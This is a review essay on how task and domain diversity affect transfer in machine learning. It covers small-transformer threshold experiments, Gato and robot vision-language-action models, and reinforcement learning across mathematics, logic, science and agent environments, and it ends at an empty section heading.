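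An apparent threshold in the number of tasks can also be due to one particular task. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks involving whole numbers. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. Accuracy on the new task was 0.3% after training on four tasks and 72% after eight. The eight tasks, unlike the four, included finding the number after a given one. When the researchers removed that task, accuracy fell to 17%. Training on sixteen tasks gave only 21%, partly because there were fewer examples of each task.

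Meng and colleagues also measured how well a simple formula could predict properties of a number from the same networks' internal states, using properties the networks had not trained on. The formula accounted for 20% of the variation after one task and 37% after 16, rising steadily in between. A tester with access to the internal states would thus have seen gradual progress while accuracy on the new task jumped and then fell back.

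### From one family to large language models

A network that can solve any eight-weight linear regression problem has learned one method, and these experiments give no evidence that it could also translate text or write code. As with critical widths, broad ability would jump only if many task families passed their thresholds at the same time or relied on the same method.

Suppose a language model trains on 100 families of tasks, and its score on new tasks in each family jumps from 0 to 100 once it has trained on a threshold number of tasks from that family. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 1,000,000 tasks, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks per family takes 25 families past their thresholds, so the average score rises by about 7.5 points with every doubling. If all the thresholds lie between 10,000 and 20,000 tasks, the average rises from 0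 to 100 as the number of tasks per family doubles from 10,000 to 20,000.

Laboratory results suggest that the number of training tasks a model needs before it can solve new ones varies widely between task families. The threshold was around 400 for replacement rules, over 16,000 for regression with eight weights, and about four times that for regression with 32. These figures come from different networks and training runs, so the comparison is rough, but they give no reason to expect a model to start solving new tasks in unrelated families at the same time.

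A real training mixture also has no single level of diversity. Researchers have measured diversity by the number of tasks, by their angle on a sphere and, in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks. A web page about cooking, for example, might contain a list to complete, a conversion of units and an argument about salt. Without an agreed way to count tasks, developers cannot tell how close a language model is to any threshold.

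Tests on language models in 2026 mostly show smooth gains. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to use tools, rewarding successful attempts. They varied the number of tasks and the number of environments, which are the settings a model works in, such as a code repository with its tests. Their measure of loss was the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tests. For mathematics and coding in the 8-billion-parameter model, it followed

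loss = floor + constant × (number of tasks)^−0.26

with an exponent of −0.41 for environments. Doubling the tasks therefore removes about 16% of the loss above the floor, and doubling the environments about 25%. The formulas accounted for more than 97% of the variation as each number grew 32-fold, which leaves little room for a jump in average performance.

The effects of the two kinds of diversity also depended on each other. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. The variety of environments mattered as well as their number. Spreading 64 software environments over eight code repositories instead of one raised success in unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

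Other studies also found improvement without a clear threshold, but their measurements were coarser. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000. The score climbed steeply between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. The only measurement in between was at 100, so it would be hard to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady gain per doubling. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports consistent gains at 50, 75 and 85 environments, but that range is too narrow to tell us much about thresholds. In *Forge* (2026), training on ten types of optimisation problem instead of three raised the average score on unfamiliar kinds of test only from 53.0 to 53.6.

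None of these studies rules out a diversity threshold in language models. The models had already trained on enormous amounts of varied text before the experiments began, and they may have passed many thresholds during that training. Raventós and colleagues could find a threshold because they trained each network from random parameters and controlled every task in its training data. A comparable test on language would require training many models from scratch on the same amount of text with different levels of diversity, then testing each on families of tasks absent from all the training text.

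## Game-playing agents and robots trained on many tasks

DeepMind's Gato was an early test of transfer between very different domains. A single network learned video games, robot control, conversation and image captioning, whereas the experiments on task diversity each used one narrow family of tasks. Some readers considered Gato a weak first form of AGI, while others thought it only combined hundreds of separate skills in one network. Later robot experiments gave clearer evidence of transfer, including one result that the researchers describe as a threshold.

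### One network for 604 tasks

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, turned every kind of data into a stream of tokens. They split images into small square patches, represented button presses as whole numbers, and sorted continuous quantities, such as the turning force at a robot's joint, into 1,024 numbered bins. They then trained Gato, a transformer with 1.18 billion parameters, to predict the next piece of text or the next action, so it learned to play a game much as a language model learns to continue a sentence.

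Gato learned by imitation rather than trial and error. For most of the simulated tasks, the researchers trained a specialist agent with reinforcement learning, recorded its episodes, and kept those that reached at least 80% of its best sustained score for Gato to imitate. About 85% of the training examples came from games, simulations and robots, and the rest were text and images. Because many tasks look alike on screen, the researchers usually began a test by giving Gato part of a recorded demonstration to show it which task to do.

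On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's level, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. Its average was 93 in a simple grid world with written instructions but only 31 across 51 standard Atari games. Controlling a real robot arm, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50.2% of attempts, against 49% for an earlier system trained only on stacking. Matching a specialist in this way shows that one model can hold many skills, but it isn't evidence that learning one task helped with another.

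Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on the 51 Atari games alone. It reached at least average human scores on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. Because the two networks were the same size, the gap suggests interference from Gato's other tasks, but the specialist may simply have had far more practice, since the Atari games supplied less than a tenth of Gato's training examples. The researchers suggest that a larger Gato would do better. They had kept it small so that it could control a real robot arm, which needed a new command 20 times a second.

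### What the other tasks contributed

To test for transfer, the researchers withheld four tasks and trained smaller versions of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on different mixtures of the remaining data. They then fine-tuned each version on 1 to 1,000 demonstrations of a withheld task. For comparison, they trained a network with random starting parameters on the same demonstrations.

| Withheld task | Pretrained on all other data | Pretrained on the same domain only | Pretrained on text and images only |
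|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Best | Second best | No better than no pretraining |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D world | Near the maximum score | Near the maximum score | Better than no pretraining |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

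The first two rows show some transfer between domains, because adding other domains worked better than training on the task's own domain alone. Text and images alone did not help with these two tasks, so the benefit probably came from other simulations of moving bodies. Reed and colleagues think training on photographs helped with the apple task because its scene looks fairly natural. They suggest that boxing gained nothing because its screen looks unlike anything else in the data.

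A similar test on simulated block stacking was less favourable to broad training. The version trained only on stacking did best overall. With a single demonstration of the new shapes, it matched a system trained on 35,000 episodes. A version trained only on simulated bodies such as the cart and pole also beat the version trained on the full mixture when there were either no demonstrations of the new shapes or a great many.

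All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block being placed on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of blue onto green, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts on a real robot, while a network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded in 0.5%. Pretraining clearly helped, but the second network had no earlier stacking data, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of Gato's games and text from the benefit of its other stacking data. The simulated results suggest that most of the benefit came from the stacking data.

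### A generalist or a store of specialists

In online discussions of the paper, one machine learning researcher compared Gato to a cloud drive that holds hundreds of trained specialists and a short program that uses a demonstration to choose between them. A new task still required fine-tuning. The researcher accepted that Gato had copied many specialists into one network but saw almost no benefit from training them together. On this view, the right baseline for a new task is the closest existing specialist, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, which requires no Gato training.

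This overstates the case a little, since two of the four withheld tasks did gain from other domains. Other participants objected to the proposed baseline because specialists are not always available to fine-tune. Some training data come from people, from programs too slow to run on a robot, or from simulated robots that could read the exact position of every object. But this doesn't show that Gato itself did more than packing.

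Oliver Sourbut's *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), an essay written deliberately as devil's advocacy, reached a similar conclusion. Sourbut read the experiments as showing that fine-tuning is fast after pretraining on closely related tasks, slow without pretraining, and slower still after pretraining on distracting tasks. The essay also compared Gato with DeepMind's 2013 and 2015 Atari networks, each of which learned one game with roughly a million parameters. By Sourbut's count, 51 networks of the 2015 design would have about 65 million parameters in total, around a twentieth as many as Gato. Sourbut was therefore not surprised that a network of Gato's size could hold so many skills.

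Sourbut guessed that Gato identifies each domain from the format of its data, since text, images and joint positions are fed in differently, and then uses largely separate skills for each. Any shared skills would be in processing images and other inputs, not in planning generally. In a plot from Reed and colleagues' paper, the internal states halfway through the network formed a separate cluster for each task, and clusters from the same domain lay close together. This fits Sourbut's guess but doesn't prove it, because a network that shared skills between domains would also need to represent which task it was doing. Sourbut proposed further tests, including more withheld tasks and a version of Gato trained without any images.

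Defenders of the broad approach expected transfer to come with scale. Gato was perhaps a hundredth the size of similar agents that some companies were planning, and one participant would have been surprised to see much transfer from such a small model trained on so few tasks. The critic agreed that a larger model might show some transfer, but expected that, with the same compute, training on a moderately broad set of relevant tasks would work better than either extreme.

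Another proposed explanation for the limited transfer is that an Atari game looks almost the same every time, so a network can do well with shortcuts that work only in that game. Photographs vary so much that such shortcuts fail, and the network has to learn features that are useful elsewhere. The evidence came from CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, where networks developed recognisable visual features only for the parts of the game that the designers had randomised. If this is right, even a large number of Atari games would produce little transfer, which agrees with the finding by Goddard and colleagues that tasks have to be widely spread as well as numerous.

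Gato's lack of transfer looks better when compared with earlier failures. A few years before, training one network on several Atari games usually made it worse at each, and researchers needed special techniques to get mediocre play on 57 games at once. Gato handled ten times as many tasks with an ordinary transformer. It showed that interference between very different domains need not be severe, without showing that the domains help each other.

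### Learning from videos of people

DeepMind's next agent of this kind, RoboCat, concentrated on transfer between robots. According to *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023), this was probably because nobody could tell whether images and Atari games had helped Gato with its robot tasks. Most developers now start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations. The result is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements.

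Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether such a model could also learn from people. They used π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded 14 hours of household tasks, and software tracked their hands in three dimensions. The researchers treated the human hand as another robot arm, with the same training objective and no special step to match the two. They could not reliably measure how far open a hand was, so the model learned when to grip from robot data alone.

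Each of the four tests included something that appeared only in the human video. The researchers fine-tuned one model on robot demonstrations of the most similar task and another on an equal mix of those demonstrations and the video.

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
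| Tidying jewellery on a dresser | An unfamiliar bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into two cartons | The rule of sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show success rates, the third shows the share of objects placed correctly, and the last shows sorting accuracy. Egg sorting is the clearest case of a new skill. A robot that had only packed eggs put them into the two cartons more or less at random, with about 50% accuracy. After training on the video, it placed four more eggs correctly on average.

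The model learned both what to do and how to do it from human video. For the two tidying tasks, one part of the system chooses the next step in words and another part carries it out. When only the first part had trained on human video, the robot followed its instructions incorrectly. Told to pick up a spice bottle, it reached for one that was already on the tray. When only the second part had trained on the video, the system kept telling the robot to pick up a bottle it was already holding. Training both parts on the video worked best.

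On two of three tasks, human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. On the third, clearing the table, the robot's own data worked much better, and human video was about as useful as 400 demonstrations by a different type of robot. Human video therefore seems to help a robot roughly as much as data from another type of robot.

### A threshold or a steep slope

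The main experiment repeated these tests with six versions of the model, which differed in how much robot data they were trained on before fine-tuning. The first used none. The next four used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task on the robots used in the tests, and the last added data from many other types of robot to the full set. For each version, Kareer and colleagues measured how much the human video added to the score.

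| Robot data before fine-tuning | Gain from human video |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 25% of combinations | None |
| 50% | None on the dresser and possibly a loss; much less than at 75% on the spice rack |
| 75% | Clear gains |
| 100% | Clear gains |
| 100% and other types of robot | Largest gains |

The researchers conclude that transfer appears once pretraining passes "a critical threshold". Their measurements support the weaker claim that transfer grows with pretraining and is small or absent when there is little of it. Each score comes from 20 to 40 attempts, so for a task with a success rate near 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 11 to 16 percentage points. If the true gain on the spice rack rose evenly across the six versions, from zero to the 39 points in the earlier table, the gain for the 25% version would be about 8 points, too small to distinguish from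 zero. A steady rise could therefore look like a flat stretch followed by a jump.

The flat stretch up to 50% on the dresser task is somewhat harder to explain this way, but the measurements are too far apart to show whether the change happened at one point or across the range from 50% to 100%. The amount of robot data also grew along with its diversity, so either could be responsible. The last version adds a different kind of data, so it is not a further step on the same scale. A more conclusive experiment would keep the number of hours fixed, test many levels between 25% and 100%, and run hundreds of attempts at each.

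Whatever the shape of the curve, an observer who tested only the robot's existing skills could have missed its growing ability to learn from a new source of data. On the egg task, models fine-tuned on robot data alone stopped improving as pretraining grew, while models that also had the video kept getting better. On the dresser task, increasing pretraining from 75% to 100% did nothing for the models with robot data alone but greatly improved those that also had the video.

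A possible sign of the change appeared in the model's internal states. With no robot pretraining, the states for human and robot data formed separate clusters, and the clusters overlapped more as pretraining widened. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots, which only roughly represent states with many more dimensions. Measuring the overlap numerically might let developers predict the change.

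This kind of transfer could speed up progress in many household tasks at once, because people can record themselves far more cheaply than they can operate robots. Kareer and colleagues expect larger models to be able to use other data that are hard to use now. But their own video took more work than casual footage, because participants repeated each task while keeping their hands in view and annotators described every step. Recording and labelling thousands of hours of video this way would take time, which would slow the effect of even an abrupt change in what models can learn.

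### Robots that were absent from training

A harder test is whether a model can control a robot it has never trained on. Until recently, models mostly failed this test, even when they had trained on dozens of types of robot. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how models represent movement. Most learn arbitrary codes for each motion. LAP instead trains the main part of the model to describe movements in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", using language it learned in its earlier training on text. A smaller attached network produces the robot's commands.

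The researchers tested a version with three billion parameters on three unfamiliar robots, though one was a familiar arm with a new gripper and camera position. The model attempted two tasks on each robot, 20 times each, and succeeded more than half the time on average, about twice as often as the best alternative. The publicly released models they tested never succeeded. The test included only single-arm robots, and harder jobs such as hanging up a roll of tape still required fine-tuning.

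Zha and colleagues gave the closest alternatives the same design and training data and changed only how they represented movement, so the improvement did not come from more robots or a larger model. They also trained models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. As size increased, errors on withheld data fell steadily for the version that represented movement in words, while the usual version stopped improving and then got worse. Anyone extrapolating from the usual version would have concluded that scale would not help. Transfer can therefore improve quickly in calendar time when somebody finds a better method, even if it changes smoothly with size and data.

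Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, also found that how far robot skills carry over depends on the training method. They trained a model called VLAct on one-armed and two-armed robots, then fine-tuned it for a simulated humanoid absent from that training. With all the humanoid data, it succeeded in 54.0% of attempts, against 48.8% for a model built on the same kind of vision-language model but without robot pretraining. With only a fifth of the data, it still reached 49.5%. Pretraining on other robots thus reduced the humanoid demonstrations needed to match the other model by about four-fifths, but raised the final score by only five points.

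In their preliminary experiments, the researchers pretrained a model with one form of output stage, the final part that turns the model's internal states into movements. The model performed well when they kept that form for fine-tuning but poorly when they switched to another, because it had learned about movement in a way that only one kind of output stage could use. Training with three forms at once largely solved the problem. A developer who had tested the first model only with its original output stage would have overestimated how general its knowledge was.

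Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* that large-scale pretraining across robot types "is not essential". They compared it with training on a varied set of tasks for the target robot. In simulation, training on the target robot raised success at opening a laptop from 20% to 38% and at lifting a pot from 18% to 39%. They attribute the result to low-quality examples in the large collections and differences in how robots move.

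Two simulated tasks, both of which the model had already practised, are weak evidence for a general rule. The result is also compatible with the other findings. A developer with plenty of good data for one robot may gain little from other robots' data, while LAP was tested on robots for which it had no data. Song and colleagues still relied on training across many tasks, since their simulated collection covered 36. Their finding resembles Gato's results on block stacking, where the closest data helped most.

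### How far the criticism of Gato still holds

The critics described Gato fairly. It matched or trailed specialists on most tasks, and the clearest benefits came from closely related data. Their doubt about mixing distant domains has held up less well. The review *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies have removed web data from the training of robot models and confirmed its importance. It also mentions a robot that moved a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift on request. Robot demonstrations don't teach a model what she looks like, so the robot had to combine knowledge from the web with a skill from robot training. Separate specialist models could not do that unless somebody connected them.

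Distant domains still interfere with each other. Stulp and colleagues point out that training a whole model on robot movements can make it worse at following written instructions. One remedy, also used in LAP, is to stop the part that produces movements from changing the part that processes language. Yang and colleagues likewise froze the lower half of their language model during robot training, which added 3.7 points on one benchmark. These designs get transfer from language to movement partly by limiting how much the two share, so they keep some of the separation Sourbut suspected in Gato.

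General-purpose language models can now control simulated robots as well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. In Gato's experiments, pretraining on text and images had been useless or harmful for controlling simulated bodies. The new result doesn't measure transfer, because without a comparable model trained on less varied data, nobody can tell how much the text, code or any robot data in the training set contributed.

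Models built for robots are still far from reliable on broad tests. RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, listed 35 systems in August 2026. The best succeeded in 19% of attempts, and VLAct came sixth with 7.6%. VLAct succeeded 15% of the time on tasks that need precision but less than 1% of the time on tasks that need memory, so pretraining that carries over to a new robot body does not improve every skill equally.

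## What reinforcement learning in one domain does to the others

Gato and most of the robots learned by imitation. Language models start in a similar way, with pretraining on text from many domains. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve them at particular tasks, most often mathematics and coding. If RL in mathematics also made a model better at law, medicine and planning, narrow training could raise competence broadly and quickly. Experiments on open models have had mixed results, which seem to depend largely on what the model had already learned in pretraining.

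### Learning from checked answers

RL works most easily where a program can check the answer. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The method makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are wrong, there is no correct attempt to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from that problem. RL of this kind therefore works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

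### Released models and controlled runs

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first tested for transfer by comparing 18 released models, whose developers had disclosed their RL data, with the models they started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and knowledge-based fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task in a model's RL data and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds.

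A few extreme results strongly affect those averages. Outside their training domains, three models lost more than 23 points each and one gained 24. The median change was a loss of 2.5 points, and 12 of the 18 models got worse. Only 10 of the 18 improved even in their own domains. Results were erratic even across three sizes of one coding model. Outside coding, the 3-billion-parameter version gained 2.6 points, the 7-billion version lost 23.3, and the 14-billion version gained 24.3. Such swings may partly reflect whether a model gives its answer in the format the test requires.

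The released models also differed in their data and training settings, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, coding or knowledge-based questions. None of the three improved significantly outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 elsewhere, because a loss on knowledge-based questions outweighed a gain in coding. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions got worse at them and better at mathematics.

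Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between domains that need similar reasoning. Mathematics and coding both proceed by exact steps, whereas answering a legal question may depend on interpreting a long document. Their own checks gave more mixed results than this conclusion suggests. When they trained a different model, with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain.

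Similarity also matters within a set of benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. A model with 7 billion parameters gained 7.3 points on the most similar group and 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3 on the next three, but lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. The steady decline across the groups is better evidence that similarity matters than the loss on the last group.

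Hu and colleagues probably found less transfer because of the model they started from. Their main model had already been trained on step-by-step solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so it may already have had the general habits that RL tends to bring out, such as working through a problem in steps. Studies that start from models that have only been pretrained find much larger effects.

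### Mathematics training, and who writes the solutions

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems alone, using two methods. With RL, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for correct answers. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written for the same problems.

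| Average accuracy | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false statements | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The middle row probably overstates transfer, because a single planning test accounts for most of the rise. The score on that test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after RL and to 68.6% after imitation. On the other three tests in the row, RL added 9.5 points on average and imitation added 0.9. The low starting score on the planning test suggests that the pretrained model often failed to answer in the required form. If so, much of the rise has little to do with planning.

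The contrast is sharper in the bottom row, where imitating mathematics solutions more than halved the model's accuracy on tasks that need little reasoning, while RL on the same problems raised it. Huan and colleagues also found that, among more than 20 released models, those trained with RL kept or improved their other abilities more often than those trained by imitation.

RL differs from imitation in at least two ways, because it uses a reward and the model learns from its own writing. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* separates these and reports that transfer comes from training on the model's own outputs (on-policy training), whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. A model that imitates another's writing has to change many of its word choices, including some it needs for other tasks.

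The measurements mostly fit this explanation. RL changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did, and in mathematics it mainly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so". The changes in the model's internal states fit less well. On the tasks in the bottom row, those states moved almost as far after RL as after imitation (36.9 against 38.2 on the paper's scale), although accuracy rose after RL and collapsed after imitation. The comparison still shows that some apparent interference between domains comes from the training method, because both runs used the same mathematics problems.

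### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time, then tested it on all four. The logic problems involved characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each test score rose during training.

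| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores improved by roughly 20 points whatever the model trained on, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems. Training on logic raised the model's logic score from 21% to 97.7%, but training on any other domain never raised it above 33%. In the final tests, which the researchers ran separately, the logic-trained model scored 88.1% on logic. Puzzle scores likewise improved substantially only with puzzle data.

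Science falls in between, but the evidence that training on mathematics or logic made the model better at it is weak. The science test, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model started at about 10%, which means it often gave no usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 20% and training on logic raised it to 22%, both still below guessing. Those gains may come entirely from learning to finish an answer properly.

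### Why the order of training matters

Yang and colleagues also trained the model on one domain and then another. In the final tests, the order made a large difference for mathematics and science:

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

Training on mathematics before science slightly helped both domains, while the reverse order hurt both. In the reverse order, the later mathematics training pushed the science score back to about the level of guessing. Science training also lowered the logic score, from 88.1% to 83.0% when science came after logic and to 80.5% when science came first.

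Yang and colleagues do not identify the cause of the asymmetry. A small training step on one domain changes the other's loss in proportion to g_A · g_B, the dot product of their gradients. This product is the same in both directions, so at any one point in training the two domains help or hurt each other's loss equally. Any asymmetry in loss therefore has to build up over many steps. Training on science first produces different parameters from training on mathematics first, so the same mathematics problems can then have a different effect. Accuracy can also respond unequally to equal changes in loss.

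Results for pairs of domains did not predict the result for three. Training on mathematics before logic lowered the logic score by 0.3 points, and training on science before logic lowered it by 7.6. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic lowered it by 24.3. That order gave an average score of 56% across the three domains, compared with 70% for the reverse order.

Both sequences used the same 15,000 problems, so the 14-point gap comes from the order or from chance variation between runs. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varies sharply with the training domain. It proposes using gradients during training to choose the next domain by how much it would help the others.

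### Skills the model already had

Transfer to logic may be weak because of what models learn in pretraining, even if logic and mathematics have much in common. RL may mostly draw out skills that a model already has, and pretraining text contains far more mathematics than logic puzzles. Almost any RL could then improve mathematics, while logic would need its own training data. The main difficulty in interpreting all these experiments is that their results depend on the model's pretraining as well as the relationship between domains.

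*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. The researchers trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Performance in mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved readily after RL in other domains. Performance in logic, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables improved mainly after training on data from the same domain. RL in other domains also raised scores more on easy mathematics and coding tests than on hard ones. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining explains the pattern, but they did not vary the pretraining data to test this.

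*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that controlled both pretraining and RL. RL reliably carried a reasoning skill into a new context only if pretraining had included enough examples of that context, though the amount needed was small.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compares training on mathematics problems with training on ordinary chat requests, also supports this. RL on chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as RL on mathematics did. Open-ended writing, by contrast, improved most when the model trained on open-ended requests and another model scored its replies. A simple check of correctness brought only limited gains. This may also explain why training on knowledge-based questions improved mathematics in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

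RL can do more than draw out old skills. Cheng and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On one set of contest math problems, their 7-billion-parameter RL-trained model beat the original model when both had few attempts, but the original caught up at 64. RL had mostly made existing solutions more likely. On a type of logic puzzle, the RL-trained models solved problems that the original models missed even with many attempts, which suggests that RL had taught them something new.

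If pretraining has already given a model weak skills in many domains, a short period of RL could improve all of them at once. The main RL runs by Cheng and colleagues took about three days each. Broad competence would then seem to arrive suddenly to anyone who had tested the model with one attempt per problem, but repeated attempts could have revealed the weak skills earlier. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. Where pretraining has left no such skills, developers have to supply data for each domain, and progress is likely to be more gradual.

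### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent takes many actions in a row, such as searching a shop's website and choosing a product. Training environments for agents are costly to build, so developers want skills learned in a few of them to carry over to the rest. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which kinds of environment teach the skills that carry over best. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the other three. Before RL, the model had learned from examples in every environment except Sokoban.

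| Trained in | Text describing each state | Average steps per attempt | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | 2,851 characters | 43.5 | +20.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 3,114 characters | 44.0 | +35.7 points | −3.7 points |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 3,063 characters | 33.9 | +28.7 points | −4.7 points |
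| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 1,572 characters | 42.0 | +60.6 points | −6.7 points |

All 12 results in unfamiliar environments were worse than before RL. The losses were smallest after training in environments that gave the agent a lot of information to read and required long plans. Realism seemed to matter less, since training on an abstract box puzzle preserved more skill at laboratory tasks than training on household tasks did.

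Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative. Their measure of planning is also rough, because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps and so partly reflects how often the model failed. Another explanation, suggested by the table, is that a model loses more elsewhere when it gains more in its training environment. The researchers tested this by training longer on Sokoban, until the model had gained 68 points there. It still kept more of its other skills than the models trained on shopping or household tasks.

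They also tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the text, such as the colour of a wall. This raised the combined score in the other environments by 33% after training on shopping, 7% after household tasks and 6% after Sokoban. The details mostly reduced the losses from RL rather than producing gains, since only one of the nine scores ended up higher than before RL. The earlier training on examples protected skills in the environments it covered, but made the model more likely to lose its skill at Sokoban, which it didn't cover.

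Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, got a more favourable result with five environments, including two that Liu and colleagues also used (WebShop and ALFWorld). Their 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 results in unfamiliar environments improved. The two studies may differ because Liu and colleagues' model had already practised most of the test environments and so had more to forget, while Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models without that practice.

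The average effect was small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. Training on a search task raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the shopping score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list. The order of training mattered here as well. An agent that trained on BabyAI and then on search scored 15.6 points higher in an unfamiliar crafting game than one that trained in the reverse order.

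### Larger models

These controlled studies used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, probably far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Within that range, size made little consistent difference to transfer. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Xi and colleagues measured nearly the same average gain in unfamiliar environments at 3 billion (3.3 points) as at 7 billion. These results show no crossover like those in speech and translation, but the range may be too narrow to reveal one.

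*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a test on a much larger model, with hundreds of billions of parameters. The company generated 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools and tasks, such as planning a three-day trip within a budget. RL on these tasks alone substantially improved the model on three tests of tool use in environments it had not trained on. RL only in coding and search did not improve the model on those tests.

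The artificial tasks were more like the tests than coding was, since the artificial tasks and the tests both involve calling unfamiliar tools to meet a user's request. They were also more varied, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of similarity and diversity. It does show that RL can improve a large model's performance in new environments, and that even at this size, training in two important domains did not improve a third.

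## Training domains together or separately and then merging them

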